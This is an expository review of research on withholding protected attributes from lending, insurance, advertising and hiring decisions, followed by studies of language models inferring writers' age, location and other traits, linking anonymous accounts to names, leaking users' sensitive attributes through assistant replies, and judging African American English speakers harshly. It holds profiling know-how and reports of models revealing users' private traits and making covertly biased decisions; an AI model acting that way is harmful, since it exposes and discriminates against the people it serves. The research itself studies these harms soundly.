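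The dataset records which applications the banks approved but not who later repaid, so Gillis had to simulate defaults. She fitted a model of the banks' approval decisions to about fifty characteristics, excluding race and ethnicity, and rescaled its output to match published default rates. She warns that the results do not describe actual defaults. Because the model excludes race, race has no effect of its own on the simulated defaults once the other characteristics are known. The simulation is a good test of whether information about race remains in the data, but it shows little about how a lender's model behaves when race adds something to the prediction.

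The simplest rule, used in American credit law, removes only the protected attribute. Gillis tested how well this hides the attribute by trying to predict it from the other variables. She measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the median for the Boston area, and 0.90 for whether the applicant was married. The variables it used were mostly conventional lending data, so a lender with shopping or browsing data could probably predict these attributes better.

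Gillis compared how accurately the loan data and postcodes, the textbook proxy for race, predict whether a borrower is Black. She concludes that the loan data are more accurate, and her curves support this. However, the areas under the curves printed beside that conclusion are 0.86 for postcodes and 0.79 for the loan data, so the two numbers have probably been swapped. If they have not, her conclusion is wrong. In either case, both figures are far above 0.5, the score for random guessing, and a lender that dropped postcodes would still have a good deal of information about race.

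Her second test removed race and the ten variables most strongly correlated with it. The gap between the median predicted risks of white and minority applicants narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing had little to do with race, because a model with fewer inputs has less information to distinguish people, so its predictions move closer to the average. The remaining gap does not prove that the model used a hidden proxy, since minority applicants may differ from white applicants in ways that affect their risk of default.

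A rule against proxies also needs a definition of a proxy. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed one in 2019, in a rule that would have given lenders a defence if none of an algorithm's inputs was a substitute or close proxy for a protected attribute. It dropped the provision from the final rule in 2020. Gillis doubts that proxies can be separated from legitimate inputs, because most inputs carry information about both the protected attribute and credit risk. A postcode, for example, is correlated with race, but it also shows where house prices are falling, which affects whether owners default.

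Gillis's third test reversed the rule by allowing only a short list of approved inputs, such as income, debt-to-income ratio and loan terms. Predictions bunched more tightly around the average and became less accurate. Her main worry is people whom conventional credit data do not describe. In 2010 about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had one too thin or too old to score. She argues that an approved list limited to conventional data would keep many of them out of the credit market. The simulation did not test this, because it contains little unconventional data and no such applicants.

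One proposal replaces the regulator's judgement about each input with a statistical test. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, by Bartlett and colleagues, derives the test from employment discrimination cases. As Gillis describes it, the test splits each input into a part that predicts the legitimate target, such as creditworthiness, and a remainder. If the remainder is correlated with a protected attribute, the lender may not use the input. Gillis suspects that even ordinary credit variables would fail, which might leave lenders unable to set individual prices. She is probably right that few inputs would have a remainder with no correlation, so a usable test would have to allow a small correlation.

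Another approach keeps race in the training data, so that the model can separate its effect from those of other inputs, but gives every applicant the same value for race when the model sets prices. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, finds this unstable. When many inputs are correlated, an algorithm that favours simple models may select different ones in different training runs. Models trained by the same procedure then produce noticeably different outcomes and disparities, even with race set to a common value.

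### When knowing race narrows the gap

Withholding race can also make a gap larger. Gillis gives an invented example in which ability is equally common in every group and able people default less. The lender cannot observe ability, only whether an applicant went to college, and colleges have discriminated against minority applicants.

Suppose white people make up 90% of borrowers and minorities make up the other 10%. In each group, half the borrowers have high ability and default 4% of the time, while the other half default 12% of the time. Among white people, 80% of the high-ability half and 20% of the other half go to college. Discrimination halves both college rates for minorities, to 40% and 10%.

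| | White borrowers | Minority borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who went to college | 50% | 25% |
| Actual default rate | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Average predicted risk, race withheld | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Average predicted risk, race included | 8.0% | 8.0% |

White and minority borrowers who went to college default at the same rate, 5.6%. Among those who did not go, white borrowers default 10.4% of the time and minority borrowers only 8.8%, because colleges turned away more able people from the minority group. A model without race has to give everyone who did not go to college the same rate, 10.2%, which is close to the white rate because most borrowers are white. A model that includes race can treat the lack of a degree as weaker evidence against a minority applicant.

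The example shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs in real lending data. The Boston data do not obviously fit the pattern. When Gillis let another algorithm use race in the Boston data, it predicted lower default risk for white borrowers, so race counted against minority applicants. She claims only that nobody can tell in advance whether including race will narrow or widen gaps.

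Credit scores predict default less accurately for some groups than for others. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) finds that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, is 7% to 9% worse at predicting later default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, based on their scores when they applied. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the study follows their other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, default on these debts closely tracks mortgage default. Because of this difference in accuracy, the same score is weaker evidence about some applicants than about others, and a lender that cannot consider race cannot take this into account. The difference does not by itself make a group look riskier than it is.

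### Recovering race or fitting the data better

A model may be able to recover race from its inputs without predicting any better as a result. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much of machine learning's advantage in predicting mortgage default comes from recovering race, which they call triangulation, and how much comes from fitting the data more flexibly.

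The two are easy to confuse. Suppose very high and very low values of an input are both associated with more defaults, while race makes no difference. A straight-line model cannot represent that pattern and gives nearly everyone the average risk. A more flexible model assigns a higher risk to both extremes, so if one racial group has more people at the extremes, its average predicted risk rises. Now suppose the input has a straight-line effect, but one group defaults more often at every value and has more people at the extremes. The flexible model will again assign a higher risk to the extremes, but this time because extreme values indicate group membership. As with the two car insurers, nobody could distinguish these cases using only the predictions.

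Fuster and colleagues used 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013, and counted a borrower as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They fitted each model to 70% of the loans and tested it on the rest, once without race as an input and once with it. The simplest model was a logistic regression, the conventional statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes. A second version sorted income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio into bins, so that risk did not have to rise or fall steadily with each. The third was a random forest.

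| Model | AUC without race | AUC with race |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8522 | 0.8526 |
| Logistic regression with bins | 0.8569 | 0.8573 |
| Random forest | 0.8634 | 0.8641 |

If the random forest owed its advantage to inferring race from the other inputs, adding race to the binned regression should have closed most of the gap between the two models. It accounted for only 2% to 8% of the total improvement, depending on the measure of fit. Adding race last, to the random forest, accounted for 9% to 23%. The first comparison is more informative, because adding race would do little to improve a random forest that had already inferred it. In a variant that let race interact with the other inputs, race accounted for about 31% of the gain in precision (the share of predicted defaults that happen), but less than 9% on the other two measures.

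Race could be recovered from the loan data, but recovering it did little for overall accuracy. The random forest extracted somewhat more information about which borrowers were Black or Hispanic than the regressions did. Fuster and colleagues call it "strikingly better" at this, which is fair judging by R² (0.081 against 0.062 for the binned regression) but overstated judging by AUC (0.753 against 0.749). Black borrowers take out a small share of American mortgages, so a change that matters a great deal to them may barely affect overall accuracy.

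The more flexible model still had unequal effects. Fuster and colleagues simulated a competitive market with each kind of model, in which lenders set interest rates from predicted default. The random forest raised the acceptance rate from 77.7% to 79.3% for Black applicants and from 90.3% to 91.1% for white non-Hispanic applicants. But among accepted applicants, the average interest rate for Black borrowers rose from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points above the market average, while the rate for white borrowers fell slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09 points below it. The gap in rates grew by over 40%, although it remained small in absolute terms. Rates also varied more within each group, with the largest increase among Black borrowers.

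These market results depend on more assumptions than the accuracy figures do. Each borrower in the data received only one interest rate, so Fuster and colleagues estimated how the same person would have behaved at another rate and adjusted that estimate using earlier research. Still, neither model in the market simulation was given race as an input, so a law that forbids lenders to consider race would treat the two models identically. A stricter law that also stopped models from inferring race would remove only part of the difference between them, perhaps a small part.

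### Borrowers whom a blind model favours

The newest large audit of a real lender found that withholding race had favoured Black borrowers. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 by an American online platform that approves and prices loans automatically, without using race or gender.

Their test compares the profits on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk correctly in a competitive market, loans to every group should earn about the same return, since riskier borrowers pay higher rates to cover their higher losses. An unusually high or low return on one group's loans means that the group is paying too much or too little for its risk. Default rates would be a worse guide because they can differ between groups even when a lender treats all applicants alike. If a lender accepts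 everyone with a default risk below 10%, for example, the accepted borrowers will be riskier on average in a group with more people just under that limit.

The platform earned an annual return of 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The platform had aimed for higher returns from Black borrowers and from men, who did default more, but it received lower ones. Cautious lenders often want higher returns from risky borrowers, which could make returns differ without any mispricing, but would have produced differences in the opposite direction here.

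Coots and colleagues trace the differences to the risk model. The platform withheld its own scores, so they trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or gender. The substitute was accurate on average for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. It was accurate for men but overestimated how often women would default. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, but American lending law does not allow it.

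This seems to contradict Gillis's college example, in which withholding race hurt the minority group. In fact the same piece of arithmetic covers both. For any two groups A and B,

$$\text{predicted gap}=\text{actual gap}-(\text{error}_A-\text{error}_B)$$

where each gap is the average for A minus the average for B, and each error is a group's actual average minus its predicted average. A model that knows the attribute and uses it accurately makes no average error for either group, so its predicted gap equals the actual one. Suppose A is the riskier group. If the blind model underestimates A's risk by more than it underestimates B's, withholding the attribute narrows the gap. If it overestimates A's risk, withholding the attribute widens it.

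The car insurer in the earlier example undercharged men by 32 on average and overcharged women by 32, so the gap in premiums was 64 smaller than the gap in costs. Black borrowers at the lending platform were in a similar position to the men, because they defaulted more often than their other characteristics suggested, while the minority borrowers in the college example defaulted less often. An auditor can tell which pattern a dataset follows only by comparing predictions with results for each group.

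Women on the platform were safer borrowers than their data suggested, so they paid more than they would have under a model that used gender. A single rule therefore moved money towards one protected group and away from another. Withholding both attributes brought groups closer together in price, but not in how closely each group's price matched its risk.

Several features of the data limit how far the result generalizes. Coots and colleagues could test only loans that the platform had approved and borrowers had accepted. Three-year loans from 2019 ran through the pandemic, when government support and payment holidays changed which borrowers fell behind. The data also had no recorded race, so the platform estimated it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It estimated gender from first names.

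BISG can badly distort an audit. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, compared it with self-identified race in small business lending and found that it made large errors for Black Americans and understated racial gaps in loan approval by 43%. If the lending platform's data contain similar errors, the real difference in profit may be larger than 7.7% against 8.3% to 8.8%, since mixing up two groups usually makes them look more alike. This is uncertain because BISG tends to misclassify Black people who live in mainly white areas, and their finances may differ from those of other Black borrowers.

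### Facebook's two audiences

Facebook provided the closest thing to an experiment on removing inputs from a working commercial system. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as existing customers, and found similar users. In 2019 the company settled lawsuits alleging that its advertising tools enabled discrimination. For housing, job and credit ads, it replaced the tool with Special Ad Audiences, a version that did not use age, gender, postcode or certain other details. The original tool stayed available for other ads.

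Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, used this overlap to compare the two versions. They uploaded source lists of known make-up, such as lists with different proportions of women, and had Facebook build both kinds of audience from each list. They then ran advertisements to the audiences and examined who received them. For gender and age, the modified tool reproduced the skew of the source list almost as strongly as the original did. They also found a skew by race, which was harder to measure because Facebook did not report users' race to advertisers.

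The audit avoids most of the difficulties of the lending studies because the same company ran both versions on the same users at the same time, and nobody had to simulate an outcome. The result also fits the tool's purpose. If men and women behave differently on Facebook, a tool designed to find people similar to those on a mostly male list will almost certainly find mostly men. A lender's model instead predicts who will repay, so sex or race matters only as far as it helps predict repayment. The audit is therefore strong evidence about tools that search for similar people, but weaker evidence about tools that predict some other outcome.

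The audit measured who was in an audience, not who applied for a job or got one. Its finding was still damaging for an input rule that had come out of a civil rights settlement. In 2022 the company, by then renamed Meta, settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences. It also agreed to build a system to reduce differences between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who saw it, an obligation that concerns results rather than inputs.

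### Car insurance after Test-Achats

A 2004 European Union directive prohibited insurers from using sex to set premiums, but let member states permit different premiums where reliable statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged this exception, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in March 2011, ruling that an exception without a time limit defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment. The court gave insurers until 21 December 2012 to comply.

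The ruling requires insurers to give the same quote to a man and a woman who are the same in every respect the insurer considers. Like the credit rules, it does not guarantee equal group averages. The European Commission's guidance on the ruling allows insurers to use other factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size, as long as they are genuine risk factors in their own right. Insurers could therefore still charge men more on average, based on factors such as their cars and mileage.

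*Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'* (McDonald, 2015) compared British car insurance quotes before and after the ban on pricing by sex for people in jobs dominated by one sex. Among young drivers, for whom sex had made the largest difference to premiums, quotes for typically male occupations rose relative to those for typically female ones. Omitted-variable bias would produce this pattern if an occupation such as plumber or nurse stood in for sex. However, insurers may have revised their occupational ratings for other reasons at about the same time, and quotes do not show how many drivers paid each price.

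The British evidence fits a partial return of the old price difference better than a complete one. Occupation is a crude guide to sex for most jobs, so a young woman in a mixed occupation lost most of the discount she used to receive, while one in a mostly female occupation kept more of it. The ban therefore shifted costs among people of the same sex, depending on how typical their occupations were for that sex.

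### Criminal records and the missing box

Many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, named after the tick-box on job application forms that asks about convictions. The laws usually delay the question until later in the hiring process rather than forbid it, so that applicants with criminal records can get as far as an interview. Critics feared that employers who could no longer see applicants' records would use race to guess who had one, and reject Black applicants who did not.

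In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested this by sending about 15,000 fictitious online applications from young men for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there. They randomly assigned felony convictions and names typical of Black or white men, so that neither was connected with anything else on the form.

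Before the laws, employers that asked about records called back 63% more of the applicants without a conviction than of those with one, which confirms that the question harmed people with records. At those employers, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the employers removed the question, and 43% more afterward. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers relied on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ between Black and white men. The lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality* describe the effect as "pooling", in which employers hurt Black applicants without a record by treating all Black applicants more alike, while people with records get more callbacks.

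The random assignment makes this the strongest evidence on withheld information in hiring, but the experiment measured callbacks rather than hires, and an employer may still ask about convictions later. The experiment also gave records to Black and white applicants equally often. In the real population, Black men are more likely than white men to have convictions, and those who do stand to gain from concealment. The law's effect on Black employment overall depends on whether their gains outweigh the losses of Black men without records, which a study of fictitious applicants cannot measure.

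In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the American unemployment figures, to compare employment in places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. Among young Black men without a college degree, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. That is consistent with employers using race as a stand-in for criminal history, but the survey does not record who has a conviction, so it cannot show that the losses fell on men without one.

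Later work has weakened the evidence for this result. Burton and Wasser's *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* corrected errors in the list of laws and repeated the analysis. The estimate from the Current Population Survey hardly changed, but the much larger American Community Survey showed no statistically significant effect on employment. Burton and Wasser could not fully explain why the two surveys gave different results. A real fall of 3.4 points should have been easier to detect in the larger survey, so the true effect is probably smaller than the original estimate.

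Other studies reach more favourable conclusions with different comparisons. *Ban-the-Box Measures Help High-Crime Neighborhoods* (Shoag and Veuger, 2021) found that employment rose by up to 4% among residents of high-crime areas, where more people have records. *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (Craigie, 2020) found that people with convictions became considerably more likely to hold public-sector jobs, and found no sign of greater discrimination against young minority men. *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (Rose, 2021) used administrative records to follow people with convictions in Seattle and found almost no effect on their employment or earnings.

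These findings conflict less than they seem to. Many of the early laws covered only public employers, which have formal hiring procedures and may be less inclined to guess who has a record, whereas Agan and Starr tested private businesses. Shoag and Veuger studied neighbourhoods, so a gain for residents with records could hide a loss for neighbours without them. Rose's result suggests that employers who have to ask about records later sometimes just reject the same applicants later.

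### Comparing the designs

The mortgage studies hold the applicants constant and change the model, so any difference in predictions must come from the model or its inputs. They leave out how a lender may react to losing an input, such as by looking for new data, changing its rules on whom to accept or withdrawing from part of the market. The insurance and hiring studies include such reactions but cannot cleanly separate them from other changes. The experiment by Agan and Starr is an exception, but it observed only callbacks. No study has yet had a lender price the same new applicants with and without using race and followed them all to repayment.

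A study's findings also depend on which groups it compares. Ban-the-box laws can narrow the gap between applicants with and without convictions while widening the gap between Black and white applicants. The Test-Achats ruling gave men and women with identical details identical insurance quotes, but may have raised premiums for plumbers. A legislator who withholds an input to help one group therefore has reason to measure the effect on other groups too, particularly on those members who were better off when decision-makers could see their individual information.

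The studies agree more on how inputs work than on whether withholding them helps. When an attribute predicts the outcome and is easy to infer from the remaining inputs, as sex was for Facebook's tool, banning it changes little. When it predicts the outcome but is hard to infer, it loses much of its effect, and people then pay or wait according to the average of a larger group. The second result is closer to what input rules are meant to achieve, but it is also where they most clearly leave some people worse off, such as the women who overpaid for their loans.

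## Inferring personal attributes from text

The lenders and insurers in these studies worked with tables of named columns, which a regulator can order a firm to delete. Text has no such columns, so nobody can delete a writer's age without first working out which words reveal it. A complaint about a late train may also reveal where its writer lives, how old they are and what they do for a living. The European Commission also reads the EU's rules on biometric data as permitting text as an input.

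### From posts to a profile

To profile a writer, someone gives a language model the writer's posts and asks it to guess certain attributes. The model picks out details relevant to each attribute, such as dialect words, local references and life events, and connects them with general knowledge from its training. It then returns a few guesses for each attribute, most likely first, and can include reasons for them. Earlier author-profiling programs had to learn each attribute from a large set of labelled texts, but a language model needs only the instruction, so the same model can guess age, income or mood.

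Suppose an invented forum user writes three posts:

- "Tattie holidays at last, but forty essays to mark first."
- "No ferry again today, so no fresh bread in the shop."
- "I turned ten the day the Channel Tunnel opened."

A model might produce the following profile.

| Attribute | Cue in the posts | General knowledge | Ranked guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | "tattie holidays", the ferry | Scots name for the October school break; small islands get bread by boat | Orkney, Outer Hebrides, Shetland |
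| Occupation | essays to mark | Teachers mark essays and take school holidays | secondary teacher, primary teacher, lecturer |
| Date of birth | the tunnel | It opened on 6 May 1994 | 6 May 1984 |
| Sex | none | Most teachers in Scotland are women | female, male |

The posts state no place, job or age, but some of the cues are much stronger than a single website visit. For example, hardly anyone outside Scotland says "tattie holidays". The model has no such cue for the writer's sex and guesses it only from a fact about teachers in general. If the writer is a woman, a test that counts correct answers still scores that guess the same as the date of birth.

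The model infers more from the posts than most human readers would because few people know both what tattie holidays are and when the tunnel opened. It has not added any information to the posts, so the data-processing inequality still holds.

### Reddit profiles and human guesses

Most later work builds on *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine language models on 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The models had to infer eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240th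 of the time.

Scores also rose with model size. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66% on the same comments, as one would expect if the comments contain information that weaker models cannot extract.

Reddit does not publish its users' ages or incomes, so Staab and colleagues had to label these attributes themselves. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. They could see which community each comment came from and search the web in the harder cases, while the models saw only the comments. The main results use the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3.

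The study therefore treated human guesses as the truth. GPT-4 scored a point if a Reddit user pretending to be a lawyer fooled both it and the human readers, and it got no credit for noticing something the readers had missed. The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. The study is stronger evidence about cost than about accuracy, since it shows that a cheap program can now do most of what a patient investigator could already do.

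The choice of what to score also makes the models look more capable. With 520 people and eight attributes, there were 4,160 facts to find, and the 1,066 usable labels cover only about a quarter of them. For the rest, the readers found too little to make a reasonably certain guess. GPT-4's 85% accuracy therefore applies only to the facts that readers could label, not to everything there was to know about these people. Staab and colleagues had also limited the comments to 381 communities where people were likely to reveal personal details. They rated about a quarter of all their labels as the easiest kind, for which the comments often gave the attribute more or less directly.

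The eight attributes match some input rules better than others. American credit law protects age, sex, marital status and national origin, and place of birth is a good guide to national origin. But the AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation covers none of the eight. The high scores for sex and location do not show that a model could equally well infer an attribute the ban does cover, such as religion, particularly when few people in the group share that attribute.

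### Which posts give an attribute away

A profiler that also identifies the revealing posts would be more useful for protecting privacy. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, September 2026) presents one. For each user, the system builds a graph of the people, places, jobs and habits in the posts and links each entry to its source post. When it infers an attribute, it cites the entries it relied on.

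GraphProfiler inferred 86.7% of attributes correctly on SynthPAI, a benchmark of invented users that covers the same eight attributes as the 2023 study. It reached 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories, where Khan and colleagues tested only age (80.8%) and sex (88.5%).

The PANDORA result is the better evidence. Its 208 users had stated their age or sex in the tags beside their usernames, so the correct answers did not depend on a reader's guess. Khan and colleagues also removed comments they had flagged as stating age or sex outright. But they marked answers generously, accepting an age range that contained the true age or a number close to it.

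SynthPAI is weaker evidence because a language model wrote the posts. A model writing as a 25-year-old nurse tends to include cues that another model associates with 25-year-old nurses, whether or not real ones write that way. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) describes the texts as paired with attributes that language models can reliably infer, so a high score on them is not very surprising.

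The graph did not make the guesses more accurate. The simpler method from 2023, which puts a user's whole history into one prompt, scored 88.7% on SynthPAI and 92.1% on PANDORA, although seven PANDORA histories were too long for it. Khan and colleagues ran every method on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may score higher.

To test whether the cited posts mattered, the researchers took 30 users from each dataset whose attributes GraphProfiler had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the graph and repeated the inference. For comparison, they deleted the same number of posts at random.

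| Posts deleted | Still correct on PANDORA | Still correct on SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All cited posts | 73.3% | 66.4% |
| Same number at random | 88.3% | 80.9% |

The cited posts clearly carried more of the information than others did, though they made up only about 3% of a typical PANDORA user's history. The fall after random deletion is probably due more to chance. Khan and colleagues picked cases that the system had got right once, and it would get some of those wrong on a second attempt even with nothing deleted.

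Deleting the cited posts left nearly three-quarters of the PANDORA inferences unchanged, because long posting histories tend to reveal the same information in several places. In one SynthPAI case, however, the system inferred a low income from remarks about budgeting, part-time work and student life, then changed its answer to a medium income after those posts were deleted.

### What a single comment reveals

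In *Hidden Signals in Language* (April 2026), Agarwalla and Sayer tried much simpler programs on the same PANDORA collection. They converted more than a million comments into lists of numbers and trained basic classifiers to guess a trait from one comment at a time. The traits included sex, being under 25, living in the United States and four aspects of personality.

The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a program identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. They averaged the score over both groups and subtracted the score for always guessing the larger group. The average improvement was 0.232. It ranged from 0.02, for inferring a personality trait in a community for transgender men, to 0.443, for inferring whether someone was under 25 in a community about bipolar disorder.

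These numbers are less impressive than they look. If the two groups are equal in size, always naming the same one scores 0.33, and the average improvement raises that to about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The same improvement means more where one group is much larger, but Agarwalla and Sayer tried to avoid very uneven groups. They also looked first for promising pairs of community and trait, and reported results for those. They describe no step to prevent the same person's comments from appearing in both the training and the test data. Without one, a classifier can score well by recognising a prolific commenter.

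Introversion was easier to detect in a political forum, where people wrote long arguments, than in a forum for teenagers, who wrote short jokes. Posts in a community devoted to one personality type revealed little about its members' personalities, while posts in personal finance forums revealed more, probably because people there describe their own circumstances.

GraphProfiler inferred sex far more reliably from an average of 450 comments per user than these classifiers did from a single comment. The programs differ too much to attribute the gap to the amount of text alone, but the result is consistent with weak cues adding up across many comments.

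### From attributes to names

A profile can do more harm once someone attaches it to a name. The invented islander's date of birth would probably be enough to identify them on a small island. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models can identify the people behind real accounts.

Lermen and colleagues tested a system on 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the data. The system then identified 226 of the people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. In a larger test, the system started from LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 forum accounts for the same people. It found 45.1% of the people at a setting where 99% of its answers were correct. An older technique that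 did not use language models found 0.1%.

Reddit users who discussed films in two different communities were much harder to match. At the same 99% setting, the system linked only 2.8% of them. Users who mentioned more films were much easier to link. At a looser setting, where 90% of its answers were correct, the system linked 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both communities and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

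People who publicly link two of their accounts may write more freely than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate how many people a real search would find, but they expect the rate of wrong answers to carry over better. In their main tests, though, every person had a matching account to find, which makes mistakes less likely than in a search where most people have none. They estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a search would find about 9% of those people, with 90% of its answers correct. That estimate comes from Reddit histories split into two parts, which resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts would.

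These results matter for the GDPR's definition of biometric data, which depends on whether the data can uniquely identify a person. A collection of forum posts can sometimes do this too, although it is not biometric data.

### Ordinary users

The benchmarks over-represent people who write a lot in public, and there is little research on everyone else. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade. Of these, 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with protecting conversations from direct exposure, and the remaining 8% covered attribute inference and two other subjects. Wang and colleagues point out that checking a model's guesses about ordinary users would require both their private conversations and the true facts about them, and that collecting these would itself be a serious intrusion.

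Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied inferences in conditions closer to ordinary use in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*. They built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and asked 18 regular users to judge 215 of them. The participants were more often curious than upset, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, sometimes because it was wrong or gave a distorted picture of them. They minded the inferences much less when the chatbot's provider used them than when advertisers did. The study was small and measured reactions rather than accuracy, so it gives no error rate to compare with the benchmarks.

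People are also poor at predicting what a text reveals about its writer. Wang and colleagues showed 240 American adults short texts from SynthPAI and asked which of the eight attributes a model could infer from each. The participants did little better than chance. When they then rewrote the texts to hide the attribute, they succeeded in 28% of cases, fewer than ChatGPT did. Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy, presumably because a paraphrase keeps the revealing facts.

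This is a problem for laws that rely on consent, as Colorado's does for neural data. People who agree to share a headband recording at least know that it measures the brain, but they may not know that the messages they agree to share reveal their income.

### What an assistant's replies reveal

AI assistants now write messages for their users, often with access to stored facts about them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether these messages reveal facts the assistant never states.

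In each test, Huang and colleagues give an AI assistant 27 ordinary memories about an invented user's work, hobbies and shopping, plus three records that point to one sensitive attribute, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. Someone else sends the user a routine message, for instance about a hotel for a conference, and the assistant drafts a reply. Another AI model reads the reply, without access to the memories, and makes up to three guesses about the user's private attributes.

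The reader might name diabetes by luck, or because something else in the user's background suggests it. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a control with the same user and task, but without the three sensitive records. They subtracted the rate at which the reader named the attribute in the control from the rate with the records. If the reader named diabetes in 30% of cases with the records and 5% without them, the result would be 25 percentage points. They also left out tasks that the assistant could not complete without acting on the sensitive information, so the remaining leaks were avoidable.

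The table shows the results when the assistants had an instruction not to overshare sensitive information.

| Model | Reply states the attribute | Reader infers it with one guess | Reader infers it within three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
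| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

The instruction helped, but it reduced plain statements far more than hints. Without it, GPT-6.1 Sol stated the attribute in 10.3% of cases, and the reader inferred it in 40.8%. Most of the hints came from considerate requests by assistants, such as asking for a fridge for temperature-sensitive medication, a low-sodium meal or a return before sundown on Friday. Huang and colleagues note that an assistant could just ask whether the room has a fridge.

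Two obvious remedies made little difference. When GPT-6.1 Sol spent more effort on reasoning before replying, the share of attributes inferred within three guesses stayed between 25% and 30%. Huang and colleagues also removed the name of the sensitive attribute from the memories, much like deleting the race column from a loan application. A record then listed insulin and glucose monitors but not diabetes, and the share was almost unchanged at 25.3%.

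The percentages overstate the risk from any single message. The assistant drafted five replies in each case, and Huang and colleagues counted a leak if any of the five revealed the attribute. The reader was also told to look for private facts, unlike a hotel clerk, and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. But a colleague who already knows the user might need fewer hints than a model does. The gap between stating and implying an attribute is better supported than the exact percentages, since it appeared in all five models.

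### Dialect

Models can also treat people differently because of an attribute that nobody mentioned or asked them to infer. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using a method from linguistics in which people hear similar content in two dialects and judge the speakers.

Researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and Standard American English. For example, "he be working late" in the first dialect means "he usually works late" in the second. In some tests, the two texts in each pair had the same meaning. The models then had to say what the writer was like and what job would suit them. None of the prompts mentioned the writer's race.

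The language models that Hofmann and colleagues tested linked African American English to words such as "lazy" and "ignorant". These associations were more negative than any psychologists had recorded among Americans in a series of studies going back to 1933. The models also matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in hypothetical murder trials. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved both models' statements about race but not their responses to the dialect.

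Hofmann and colleagues ran tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against unusual spelling adequately explained the results. Like the insurer that never calculated its customers' sex, a model can behave this way without inferring the writer's race, because it can learn the association between the dialect and the judgement directly from its training data.

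The models in that study are now old, and newer research finds a similar but smaller effect. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (September 2026) tested ten models that anyone can download. They wrote prompts about tenants, neighbours and roommates, and measured how likely each model was to continue with a given adjective. Negative adjectives were about 17% more likely on average after a sentence in African American English than after its standard equivalent. They were about 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, but about 15% less likely after the formal English of educated Nigerians.

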